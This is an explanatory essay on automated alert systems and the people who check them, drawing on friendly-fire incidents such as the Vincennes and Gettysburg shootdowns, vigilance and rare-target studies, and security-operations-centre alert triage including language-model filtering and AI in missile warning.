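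The airline schedule should have helped, but the check failed. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure. The radio warnings were also poor, because they described an aircraft by its course, speed and position, and the investigators thought pilots could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. The last warning, from the nearby frigate Sides, did give the transponder code, which an airline pilot could have recognized as his own. But it came less than two minutes before impact, and the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency because he was busy with two air-traffic controllers.

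Nobody has fully explained the imaginary descent. Fogarty suggested that the operator calling out figures had either read only ranges, which others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort data to fit the story they expect. One supposed altitude, 7,800 feet, was the aircraft's real altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell.

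The tapes also contain a possible source for the wrong speed. Aegis first gave the airliner track number 4474, then changed it to 4131. A British ship reused 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. At 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected 4474, whose recorded speed was 448 knots, and crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450. Fogarty found that the two aircraft never had the same number at the same time, but someone could still have looked up the old one. That would explain the wrong speed better than it would explain the reported descent.

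Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. His large screen could not display altitude. The air-defence officer beside him had the correct altitude on a small display in front of him, but he trusted his colleagues' reports and passed them on.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether these errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe wrote that Rogers was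 entitled to suspect the aircraft until he had proof that it was not hostile, and that he never received such proof.

If Crowe was right, the starting assumption that the aircraft was hostile was a major cause of the error. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf area each week, so over 20,000 had passed since the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship, five months earlier. The gun battle did make an attack more likely, since Iranian fighters had flown during a battle in April. But most of Crowe's other evidence fitted a late airliner about as well as an attacker. Airliners also used that airfield, the ships would probably not have detected this one's weather radar, and its pilot, not having heard the warning, had no reason to turn away. Crist ordered a correction to guidance that labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

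Crowe had a serious counterargument that a captain who waits for proof may lose his ship. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. But an officer on the Sides, watching the same aircraft as the Vincennes, judged that it was no threat based on its course, its lack of radar emissions, and the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships. Others on the Sides were shouting that it was a commercial flight. The timeline doesn't record any of this reaching the Vincennes.

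Later criticism extended to the investigation. Central Command had appointed one of its own staff to examine the actions of ships in its region. The public also heard the crew's version first. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Fogarty's findings with Crowe's initial account, in which the aircraft was diving at more than 500 mph outside its air corridor. It was in fact climbing, more slowly, inside the corridor. According to Fandom's online encyclopedia entry *Iran Air Flight 655*, critics later alleged a cover-up of where US forces had been during the gun battle, which Crowe denied. Fogarty's report does record that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides, publicly criticized Rogers as too aggressive.

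### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The crew of the Vincennes mislabelled an aircraft that the ship's system had measured correctly. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence systems misclassified aircraft, and their crews accepted the wrong classifications. A Patriot's computer classifies what its radar detects partly by speed and flight path, and can recommend or carry out an engagement.

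On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The soldiers queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their main communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of friendly aircraft that other units had.

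A British board of inquiry found several causes. The classification rules were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed, apparently without its crew noticing. The lack of an IFF reply therefore seemed to confirm the computer's label, but a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder would not have replied either.

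Two more incidents followed. On 24 March a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him because he believed it was an enemy system. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, after the system and its operators misidentified his jet as an Iraqi missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticized poor IFF performance and largely automatic operation, which encourages automation bias. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties among about 60 Patriot units. This created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so an error rate of one in a million could produce a few shootdowns. Iraqi ballistic missiles were far rarer, and Patriots engaged nine. Two of the roughly 11 objects they fired at were therefore friendly aircraft.

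### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

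The Navy published a redacted report of its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the two jets were wrongly tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly" and were mistaken for anti-ship cruise missiles. Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked with missiles and drones that night. Neither this account nor TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* makes clear whether software or a person first labelled the jets as missiles. It is also unclear how long the captain had to decide, but the two shots were only about a minute apart.

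The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and TWZ reports that the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. They also believed that Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, was working, although it had been down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing had limited the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. So a missing friendly reply was about as likely from a friendly aircraft as from an enemy one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), but the watch would have treated it as strong evidence of an enemy.

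The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed, but they could still have called the carrier Truman, whose crew knew which aircraft had yet to return. Aircraft returning to a carrier fly towards the ships, as anti-ship missiles do, so an accurate count of returning jets was especially valuable. But the cruiser's crew had missed the planning for that day's strikes, and their ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

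The investigators found that the decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Navy later found related IFF problems across its surface fleet and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

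After the first shot, the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and somebody called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters crashed over Kuwait during an Iranian attack late on 1 March 2026, US Eastern time. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, a description that at first suggested missiles fired from the ground. But early reports from anonymous sources, repeated in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired all three missiles. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), Kuwaiti forces declared the jets hostile when they appeared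 on radar.

Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists three US F-15Es as lost to friendly fire. No final investigation appears to be public, and automated classification may have played no part in the losses. Until one is published, the case is poor evidence about automated alerts.

### Checks and their cost in seconds

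The times below are estimates of how long it takes to read a display or complete a radio call. An aircraft flying at 380 knots covers a nautical mile in about 9.5 seconds, so it gets roughly a mile closer during every ten seconds of checking.

| Check | Cost in seconds | Case that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Read altitude and speed from the display twice, ten seconds apart | 10–15 | Vincennes |
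| Repeat the IFF question at the object's present position | 5–10 | Vincennes |
| Question a known friendly aircraft, to test the IFF equipment | 5–10 | Gettysburg |
| Ask the carrier or air base which aircraft are still flying | 10–20 | Gettysburg |
| Look for late as well as scheduled flights, in one time zone | 10–30 | Vincennes |
| Ask another unit what it sees, without suggesting a label | 15–20 | Vincennes, the Tornado |
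| Give a radio warning that includes the transponder code, and wait | 20–30 | Vincennes |
| Wait until a rocket's motors stop, then calculate its impact point | 120–300 | Norwegian rocket |
| Order "hold fire" at the first report of a friendly target | 2–5 | Gettysburg |

On the Vincennes, comparing two altitude readings would have been worth letting the aircraft fly a mile closer. In the last minute before launch, the airliner was climbing about 300 feet every ten seconds, but the crew reported that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, or about 1,000 feet every ten seconds. Two readings would have shown that it was climbing, and the crew had time to compare them in the 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

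One person doing all seven checks for an aircraft one after another would need between 75 and 135 seconds. Rogers had longer than that, but not enough time while he was also fighting gunboats, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had only one minute. A cruise missile flying low at 600 knots may come over the radar horizon about 15 miles away, 90 seconds before it hits. Several people therefore have to check at the same time, each with an assigned question. The crew should also do whatever it can before an alert, such as testing the IFF equipment, loading the codes and keeping a count of aircraft due back, so that those checks take almost no time when an unknown track appears.

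## What human checkers can detect and how much they can process

The captain of the Vincennes fired on an aircraft even though a display beside him showed its correct altitude. Good data help only if the checker can tell an attack from something harmless, is still paying attention, and has time to look. Each of these limits needs its own remedy. For example, rest won't help a reviewer recognize a pistol in a picture too coarse to show one, and a sharper picture is little use to an analyst with 600 alerts to check in a day.

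### Differences a person cannot see

Suppose a camera records 1,920 pixels across a scene 20 metres wide. An 18 cm pistol seen from the side is then about 17 pixels long, and a 15 cm phone is about 14. Enlarging the frame makes the pixels bigger but adds no detail. The reviewer needs a different view, such as one from a closer camera, or a few seconds of video showing what the person does with the object.

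The classifier may still be right about such a frame, because it can use patterns in the pixels that are too faint for a person to notice. So a reviewer who sees no gun hasn't refuted the alert. If reviewers say "no gun" for 60 per cent of pistols at this distance and 90 per cent of phones, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. An alert that had an even chance of being true still has a 40 per cent chance after a reviewer rejects it. Reviewers therefore need a third answer, "I can't tell", which sends the alert to somebody with a better view.

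An analyst who looks at encrypted network traffic can see addresses, times and amounts of data, but can't read the content. Studying the record for longer won't reveal it, but examining the computer that sent the traffic might.

### How attention falls during a watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test to find out and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Observers sat alone for two hours in front of a blank clock face whose pointer moved one step every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key in response.

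Observers missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26 per cent in the second, 27 per cent in the third and 28 per cent in the fourth. Most of the decline occurred between the first and second half-hours, so a one-hour shift would have avoided little of it. Observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their initial detection rate. Telling observers after each signal whether they had caught it also prevented most of the decline.

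Feedback is hard to give on a real watch because nobody knows about a miss when it happens. Supervisors can give it only for signals they planted themselves.

Breaks don't help every kind of checking equally. In *Why Stop after 20 Minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional baggage screeners inspect simulated X-ray images for an hour. Detection stayed roughly level with or without breaks. One likely reason is that screeners search a new image every few seconds, while Mackworth's observers waited for something to happen. This evidence suggests that breaks matter most for people who watch a quiet display for attacks the system has missed. One of the main reasons to automate alerts is to spare people that kind of watch.

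### When real attacks are rare

Checkers who stay alert still miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

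Fleck and Mitroff (2007) thought many of these misses were slips of the hand by people used to pressing "no". When they let observers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder, X-ray-like images, observers still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Hurried key presses seem to explain some misses in easy searches but far fewer in hard ones.

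The rest come mainly from observers raising their criterion for saying "yes". At the same sensitivity, going from 7 to 30 per cent misses means raising the criterion by about 0.95 standard deviations. Someone who had wrongly reported a tool in 3 per cent of empty pictures would then do so in only about 0.2 per cent. Because almost every picture is empty, this adjustment is reasonable if both errors are equally bad, but it is dangerous for a checker whose misses do far more harm than false alarms.

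Trained people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport screeners in 2013 and found that they detected more threats when half the bags contained one than when at most one in 20 did. In the same year, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added known cases to the normal work of a breast-cancer screening clinic, where well under 1 per cent of patients have cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic, but 12 per cent when they read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking the Human*, found the same effect in office work, where people handling 300 emails were more likely to fall for an attack when 1 per cent of the messages were attacks than when 20 per cent were.

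For someone who checks alerts, the rate that matters is the share of alerts that are true. In the missile-warning example this is one in 1,000. If a checker rejected 30 per cent of true alerts, a system with a hit rate of 95 per cent would, together with its checker, catch only 66.5 per cent of attacks. (Nobody has measured this for missile-warning officers, who handle few serious alerts and discuss them with others, so their figure could be much better.)

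The airport screeners detected more rare threats after a short block of bags in which half held a threat and every answer received feedback. They had become more willing to say "yes", which also leads to some extra false alarms. Airports also insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. This makes targets more common and provides feedback, as in the laboratory, but its effect on the detection of real weapons is harder to establish because screeners see so few of them.

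### What security analysts mean by a false alarm

The best-studied checkers of automated alerts work in security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor organizations' computers for intrusions. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centres. The 99 per cent in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. In the survey, one respondent said one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200. Fourteen of the 20 agreed that their tools often gave false alarms, and two disagreed.

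These numbers depend on what people count as a false alarm. Some analysts used "false alarm" only for an alert with no security-related event behind it. They called an alert a "benign trigger" if it correctly matched its rule but the activity was legitimate. For example, one detector kept reporting vulnerable versions of Java that its clients knew about and went on using. At another client, every sale of a "drop table", apparently a kind of folding table, set off an alert for database attacks, because the same words form a command that deletes data. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that benign triggers made up most of the 99 per cent.

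There is no attack in either case, so both count as false alarms in the base-rate calculation, and both take up an analyst's time. A badly written rule can be fixed by rewriting it, but dealing with a benign trigger requires information about the organization, such as which machine runs the scheduled security scans. At one centre, analysts spent time investigating a surge of strange traffic because nobody had told them about a new security tool. The distinction may also explain why an earlier interview study, by Kokulu and colleagues in 2019, found that analysts didn't regard false alarms as a serious problem, if those analysts didn't count benign triggers as false alarms.

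Even the true alerts in such datasets depend on somebody's judgement. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) used data from a centre that monitors 100,000–200,000 network addresses, and counted an alert as true if its investigation led to an incident report. A real attack that an analyst dismissed would therefore appear in the data as a false alarm. Commercial pressure makes the opposite error more likely. An interviewee told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts working for outside clients pass on many doubtful alerts because they are afraid of missing something.

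### How many alerts there are

Published alert volumes differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because some sources count everything the tools produce and others count only what reaches a person.

| Source | What it describes | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alahmadi and colleagues | Survey answers from practitioners | Under 5,000 for 45% of them; over 100,000 at some large organizations |
| *From Hype to ROI* (2026) | Figures collected from earlier publications | A few hundred to well over 10,000; about 100 at the median organization |
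| *SherAgent* (2026) | One operations centre | Thousands before filtering, hundreds of high priority afterwards |

The organizations with over 100,000 alerts had fewer than 20 analysts. That is more than 5,000 alerts per analyst, or about four seconds each in a working day with six usable hours. Analysts cannot check that many one at a time, so software must already be discarding or grouping most of them.

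*From Hype to ROI* also reports that the largest organizations get close to 1,000 alerts a day, which can't be a count of the same thing as the "well over ten thousand" in the same paragraph. It says no standard benchmark exists. Comparing two centres requires first knowing the stage at which each one counts its alerts.

The time per alert is better established for serious cases. In *SherAgent*'s user study, analysts took 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. The paper proposes a tool to speed up this work, which is some reason to suspect the figure is too high, but it is plausible for an analyst who has to look up several machines and users.

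### What analysts can do in five minutes

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) asked 12 analysts to decide whether each of six cases from their own operations centre in German-speaking Europe was a false alarm, and to explain why. The analysts had their usual tools and half an hour, or about five minutes per case.

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions, or 83 per cent, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60. For example, eleven analysts recognized that a developer's ordinary activity had caused one set of alerts, but only one could explain what made it harmless. The researchers suspect that most analysts relied on intuition.

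Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67 per cent. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions. They wrongly dismissed a threat in four of the others and gave no answer in one. One case is listed as a false alarm in the paper's table but as a true alarm in a footnote. If the footnote is right, the share of correct decisions drops to 75 per cent.

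A third of the cases were real, so these analysts also had an easier task than colleagues who see one real attack in 100 cases. Blocking software had already stopped both threats, and one participant took this as a reason not to worry: "action was prevented, it is OK".

Many participants complained of missing information. Nearly all of what they wanted, such as a machine's role or the owner of an address, was in the logs or the centre's equipment database, but they couldn't find it in time. The three strongest performers compared several fields and looked things up in both places. Neither years of experience nor confidence predicted performance well. Including the machine's role and owner in the alert would therefore probably have helped more than providing extra data. A study of 12 people in one centre can't show how common these findings are, but few studies test analysts on real alerts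 from their own workplace.

### Six hundred alerts and eight analysts

Suppose a centre receives 600 alerts a day and each needs 10 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 100 analyst-hours, but eight analysts with six usable hours each have only 48. They can check 48 per cent of the alerts properly, or spend 4.8 minutes on every alert. If they check 48 per cent and keep the rest for later, the backlog grows by 312 alerts a day.

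Which is better depends on how much accuracy falls when analysts spend less time on each alert. Suppose that six of the 600 alerts are real and that ten minutes is always enough to recognize them. Checking 288 alerts at random will find 2.9 of the six on average. Checking all 600 for 4.8 minutes each will find about 4.8 of the six, if the analysts do as well as Moosmann and colleagues' participants did on real threats. Checking every alert briefly therefore finds more attacks unless the shorter check catches less than 48 per cent of what the full one would.

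But hurried analysts also pass on more false alarms. Moosmann's participants called a false alarm real in five of 48 decisions. At that rate, the centre would pass on about 62 false alarms a day along with its five real attacks. A second 20-minute look at each of those 67 alerts would take another 22 hours, which the team doesn't have.

Grouping related alerts would give analysts more time for each case without discarding any alerts. Moosmann's six cases contained 24 alerts, an average of four each. At that ratio, 600 alerts would form 150 cases, and the team could spend 19 minutes on each. The researchers picked those cases for variety, so the ratio may not be typical. Grouping also makes analysts less likely to miss an intruder, who usually sets off several alerts, because seeing those alerts together gives them more evidence.

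### Handing the sorting to a language model

Operations centres increasingly use AI for this work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, divides it into four stages: filtering alerts, ranking them, grouping related ones, and helping an analyst investigate. Only filtering is meant to remove alerts from view. But in a centre that can check only 48 per cent of its queue, ranking also removes the lowest-ranked 52 per cent from view.

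The best common method that Tsegai and colleagues tested dismissed about 40 per cent of real attacks but raised almost no false alarms. The table applies those error rates to the 600 alerts and compares the results with those of the analysts working alone.

| Method | Real attacks found, out of six | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts check 288 alerts at random | 2.9 | 48 hours |
| Analysts give every alert 4.8 minutes | 4.8 | 48 hours, plus 22 for second looks |
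| Model discards what it thinks is harmless; analysts check the rest | 3.6 | 42 minutes |
| Analysts check the model's picks first, then others at random | 4.7 | 48 hours |

In the third row, the model finds more attacks than random checking does and saves 47 hours of work, which makes filtering tempting. But it also discards 2.4 real attacks a day, and these are unlikely to be random. A model that misclassifies a technique once will probably do so again, and an attacker who finds out which technique it is can keep using it. In the last row, the team uses the same model but keeps its staff, and it finds some of the discarded attacks.

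Newer language models may do considerably better than these error rates suggest. Buyers should still ask what share of real attacks the filter discards, since a vendor can advertise a large reduction in alerts without mentioning that figure.

### What happens to the alerts that a filter discards

A filter with calibrated probabilities can use a simple rule. If p is the probability that the alert is true, M is the cost of a miss and C the cost of pursuing a false alarm, discarding the alert is cheaper when

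p × M < (1 − p) × C, or p < C / (C + M)

With the ten-to-one cost ratio that Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In a centre where one alert in 100 is real, the average alert falls far below that, and the rule would discard it. Checking the average alert is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than 99 times as much as a false alarm. (They also add a safety rule that escalates doubtful alerts, with probabilities between 45 and 55 per cent, even when they fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 9 per cent, it can never apply.)

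For a serious intrusion, a cost ratio of 1,000 is more plausible, which puts the threshold at about 0.1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one discarded alert in 1,000 is real, the team would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen discarded alerts and find no attacks. That would take 500 analyst-hours, or more than ten days of the whole team's work. Checking a few discarded alerts every day is still worthwhile, because it would expose a worse filter much sooner. If 2.4 of every 596 discarded alerts were attacks, a daily sample of 30 would turn one up about every eight days.

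Filters also tend to grow, because when an alert keeps proving harmless, someone adds an exclusion to the rule to suppress it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there. An exclusion may have had a good reason at first, such as a backup program that looked like data theft. But if the organization later replaces that program, the exclusion still hides anything that matches it. An expiry date on each exclusion would force someone to review it.

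A team can easily read 600 AI summaries of alerts at two minutes each, which takes 20 hours. But if the record behind each alert still takes ten minutes to check, the summaries save time only because analysts no longer check it. An analyst who reads only the summary can notice that it contradicts itself, but not that it leaves out a crucial connection. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) argues that explanations must be quick to read and take little mental effort, or they will get in analysts' way. That is probably right, but an explanation that short will usually lack the detail needed to check its conclusion. Linking each statement to the log entry behind it lets the analyst check one or two of them.

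### Machine learning in missile warning

Missile-warning officers have few serious alerts and very little time for each, so AI would have to help them differently. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) lists several proposals but gives no measured results for any of them. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other systems could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd sensor readings that indicate a fault.

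If a filter in the missile-warning example removed 90 per cent of false alarms and 1 per cent of true alerts, the probability that an alert is true would rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. Officers would handle far fewer false alarms, but each remaining alert would still almost certainly be false.

A filter of this sort would have done little about the worst false alarms on record. The simulated missiles of November 1979 presumably had realistic speeds and altitudes, and the faulty circuit of June 1980 was downstream of where a track filter would run. Software designed to detect malfunctions might have done better. Training is also difficult because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers have data from test launches, satellite launches and simulations, but a real attack may resemble none of them.

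The Pentagon now wants something broader. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported on 11 September that it was looking for AI to reduce the confusion in missile defence. The request came from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the US military. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for software that fuses video, satellite images, radar, other sensor data and classified intelligence reports, and produces alerts with confidence scores. The software must deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Data will normally arrive at 20–30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Much of it will be pictures, but 25 megabytes of plain text would be about four million words, so no team of people could read this material as it came in.

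The request covers three arrangements: an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the process runs automatically. It also requires "transparent reasoning", confidence scores and a record of where the data came from, which would make an alert easier to trace. A separate list of features that would set a bidder apart includes evidence that the software is more accurate than existing systems. Because this is a request for proposals, it doesn't show how well such software works.

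If fusion software combines a satellite report and a radar report before an officer sees them, the officer cannot check whether they agree. The combined score may also include intelligence about the enemy's intentions, which the officer could then count again when allowing for the political crisis. The display should therefore keep each sensor's report available and show the intelligence separately.

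In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, says AI will be "hugely beneficial" to early warning and that the president must keep the decision to launch. But in 2022 the US promised, in a statement quoted in the same conversation, to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" about nuclear use. When software removes a track from an officer's screen, it helps to inform such a decision without any person taking part. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* similarly objects that it is unclear what human control means when leaders rely on AI assessments, or when AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they have to.

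AI could also add to the information people have to process. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis, amplify their mental blind spots and speed up escalation. Agahi expects AI to help people get through the data, though she agrees that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Either effect is plausible, depending on whether the software reduces or increases how much a person has to read.

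At 250 words a minute, a leader with ten minutes could read 2,500 words but would have no time to talk to anyone or do anything else. A 500-word page would take two minutes. It would have to include the number of missiles, which sensors had reported them, and which sensors should have reported them but hadn't. The staff would need to settle that format before the crisis, because nobody will have time to shorten the page during one.

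## How alerts and false alarms change operators' behaviour

Experience with a warning system changes how officers respond to its alerts. After false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or to ignore some alerts. After the system has missed threats, they keep watching even when it is silent. If the system is usually right, they may stop checking it at all.

### Compliance and reliance

In papers from 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance is acting as if there is a threat when the system gives an alert. Reliance is acting as if there is no threat when the system is silent. For example, a guard who runs to every alarm but also patrols the fence all night shows high compliance and low reliance.

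Compliance ought to depend on the positive predictive value. Reliance ought to depend on the negative predictive value, which is the probability that there is no attack, given that the system is silent. With b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate per case:

negative predictive value = (1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − h))

More false alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value, and more misses mainly lower the negative predictive value. In the missile-warning example, an officer would see an average of one false alarm a year and one miss every 20,000 years. Experience with such a system can reduce officers' compliance with its alerts, but it gives them almost no evidence about whether they are right to rely on its silence.

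In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested how separate the two responses are. Thirty-two students had to hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half the trials. One group had no help, another had a perfect automatic aid, and the other two had aids that were right in 60 per cent of the trials. One of these imperfect aids caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

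Misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone aid gave an alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, probably because they looked at the gauge first.

Steering error on the joystick task measured reliance on the aid, because students who watch the gauge while the aid is silent steer worse. Before any failure or alert, the average error was 182 with the miss-prone aid, 243 with the false-alarm aid, and no more than 131 in either of the other groups. The false-alarm result is odd because that aid never missed a failure, so students had no reason to watch the gauge while it was silent, yet they apparently did.

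Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. The many alerts may have distracted the students. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, and may have damaged trust in the aid as a whole. Finally, the students may have looked ahead to prepare for the next alert, which is sensible when 44 per cent of alerts are false, although it didn't make them any faster. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms can reduce both compliance and reliance. It doesn't establish that they reduce reliance more than misses do, because each group had only about eight people and the difference in steering between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant.

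Wickens, Dixon and colleagues found similar evidence in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, which tracked pilots' eyes while they flew simulated drones. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks. In Meyer's scheme, only misses should have this effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found no such crossover in four experiments with 256 students. They cite several studies that did, including Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. The students in Manzey's experiments had to open a menu to check anything, so the computer counted only deliberate checks, while the joystick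 task would also pick up a glance.

### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in compliance after false alarms. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described a series of experiments on the effect in which he told volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and then announced another. Their bodies reacted less strongly to the second threat than to the first. However, an officer who is less afraid may still follow the checklist.

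In a later experiment, reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10 per cent answered all the alarms or none.

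Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 per cent are true, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75 per cent of the time. Someone who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5 per cent of the time, and still misses three-quarters of the real events. Perhaps matching feels like a compromise between wasting effort and ignoring every warning.

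In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues found more people who answered nearly every alarm or almost none. Students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers as faulty, and they could not check whether it was right. They gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one. The share of true alarms was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. At 70 and 90 per cent, most students answered almost every alarm. In the groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90 per cent of alarms, another 16 answered some of them, and three answered nearly all.

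The 16 participants who ignored nearly every alarm mostly chose well under the experiment's scoring. It penalised a miss and a false alarm equally, so answering an alarm was worthwhile only if it was more than 50 per cent likely to be true. If a miss were ten times as bad, the same behaviour would be a serious mistake at every level of reliability tested. In the missile-warning example, only about one alert in 1,000 is true, but checking each one is still justified because an unanswered nuclear attack is far worse than 1,000 wasted checks.

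### Why air traffic controllers didn't ignore true alerts

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, found little sign of the cry-wolf effect in radar records, although investigators have partly blamed it for some aircraft collisions. They analysed 495 conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close. Overall, 45 per cent were false, with a range of 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers there responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

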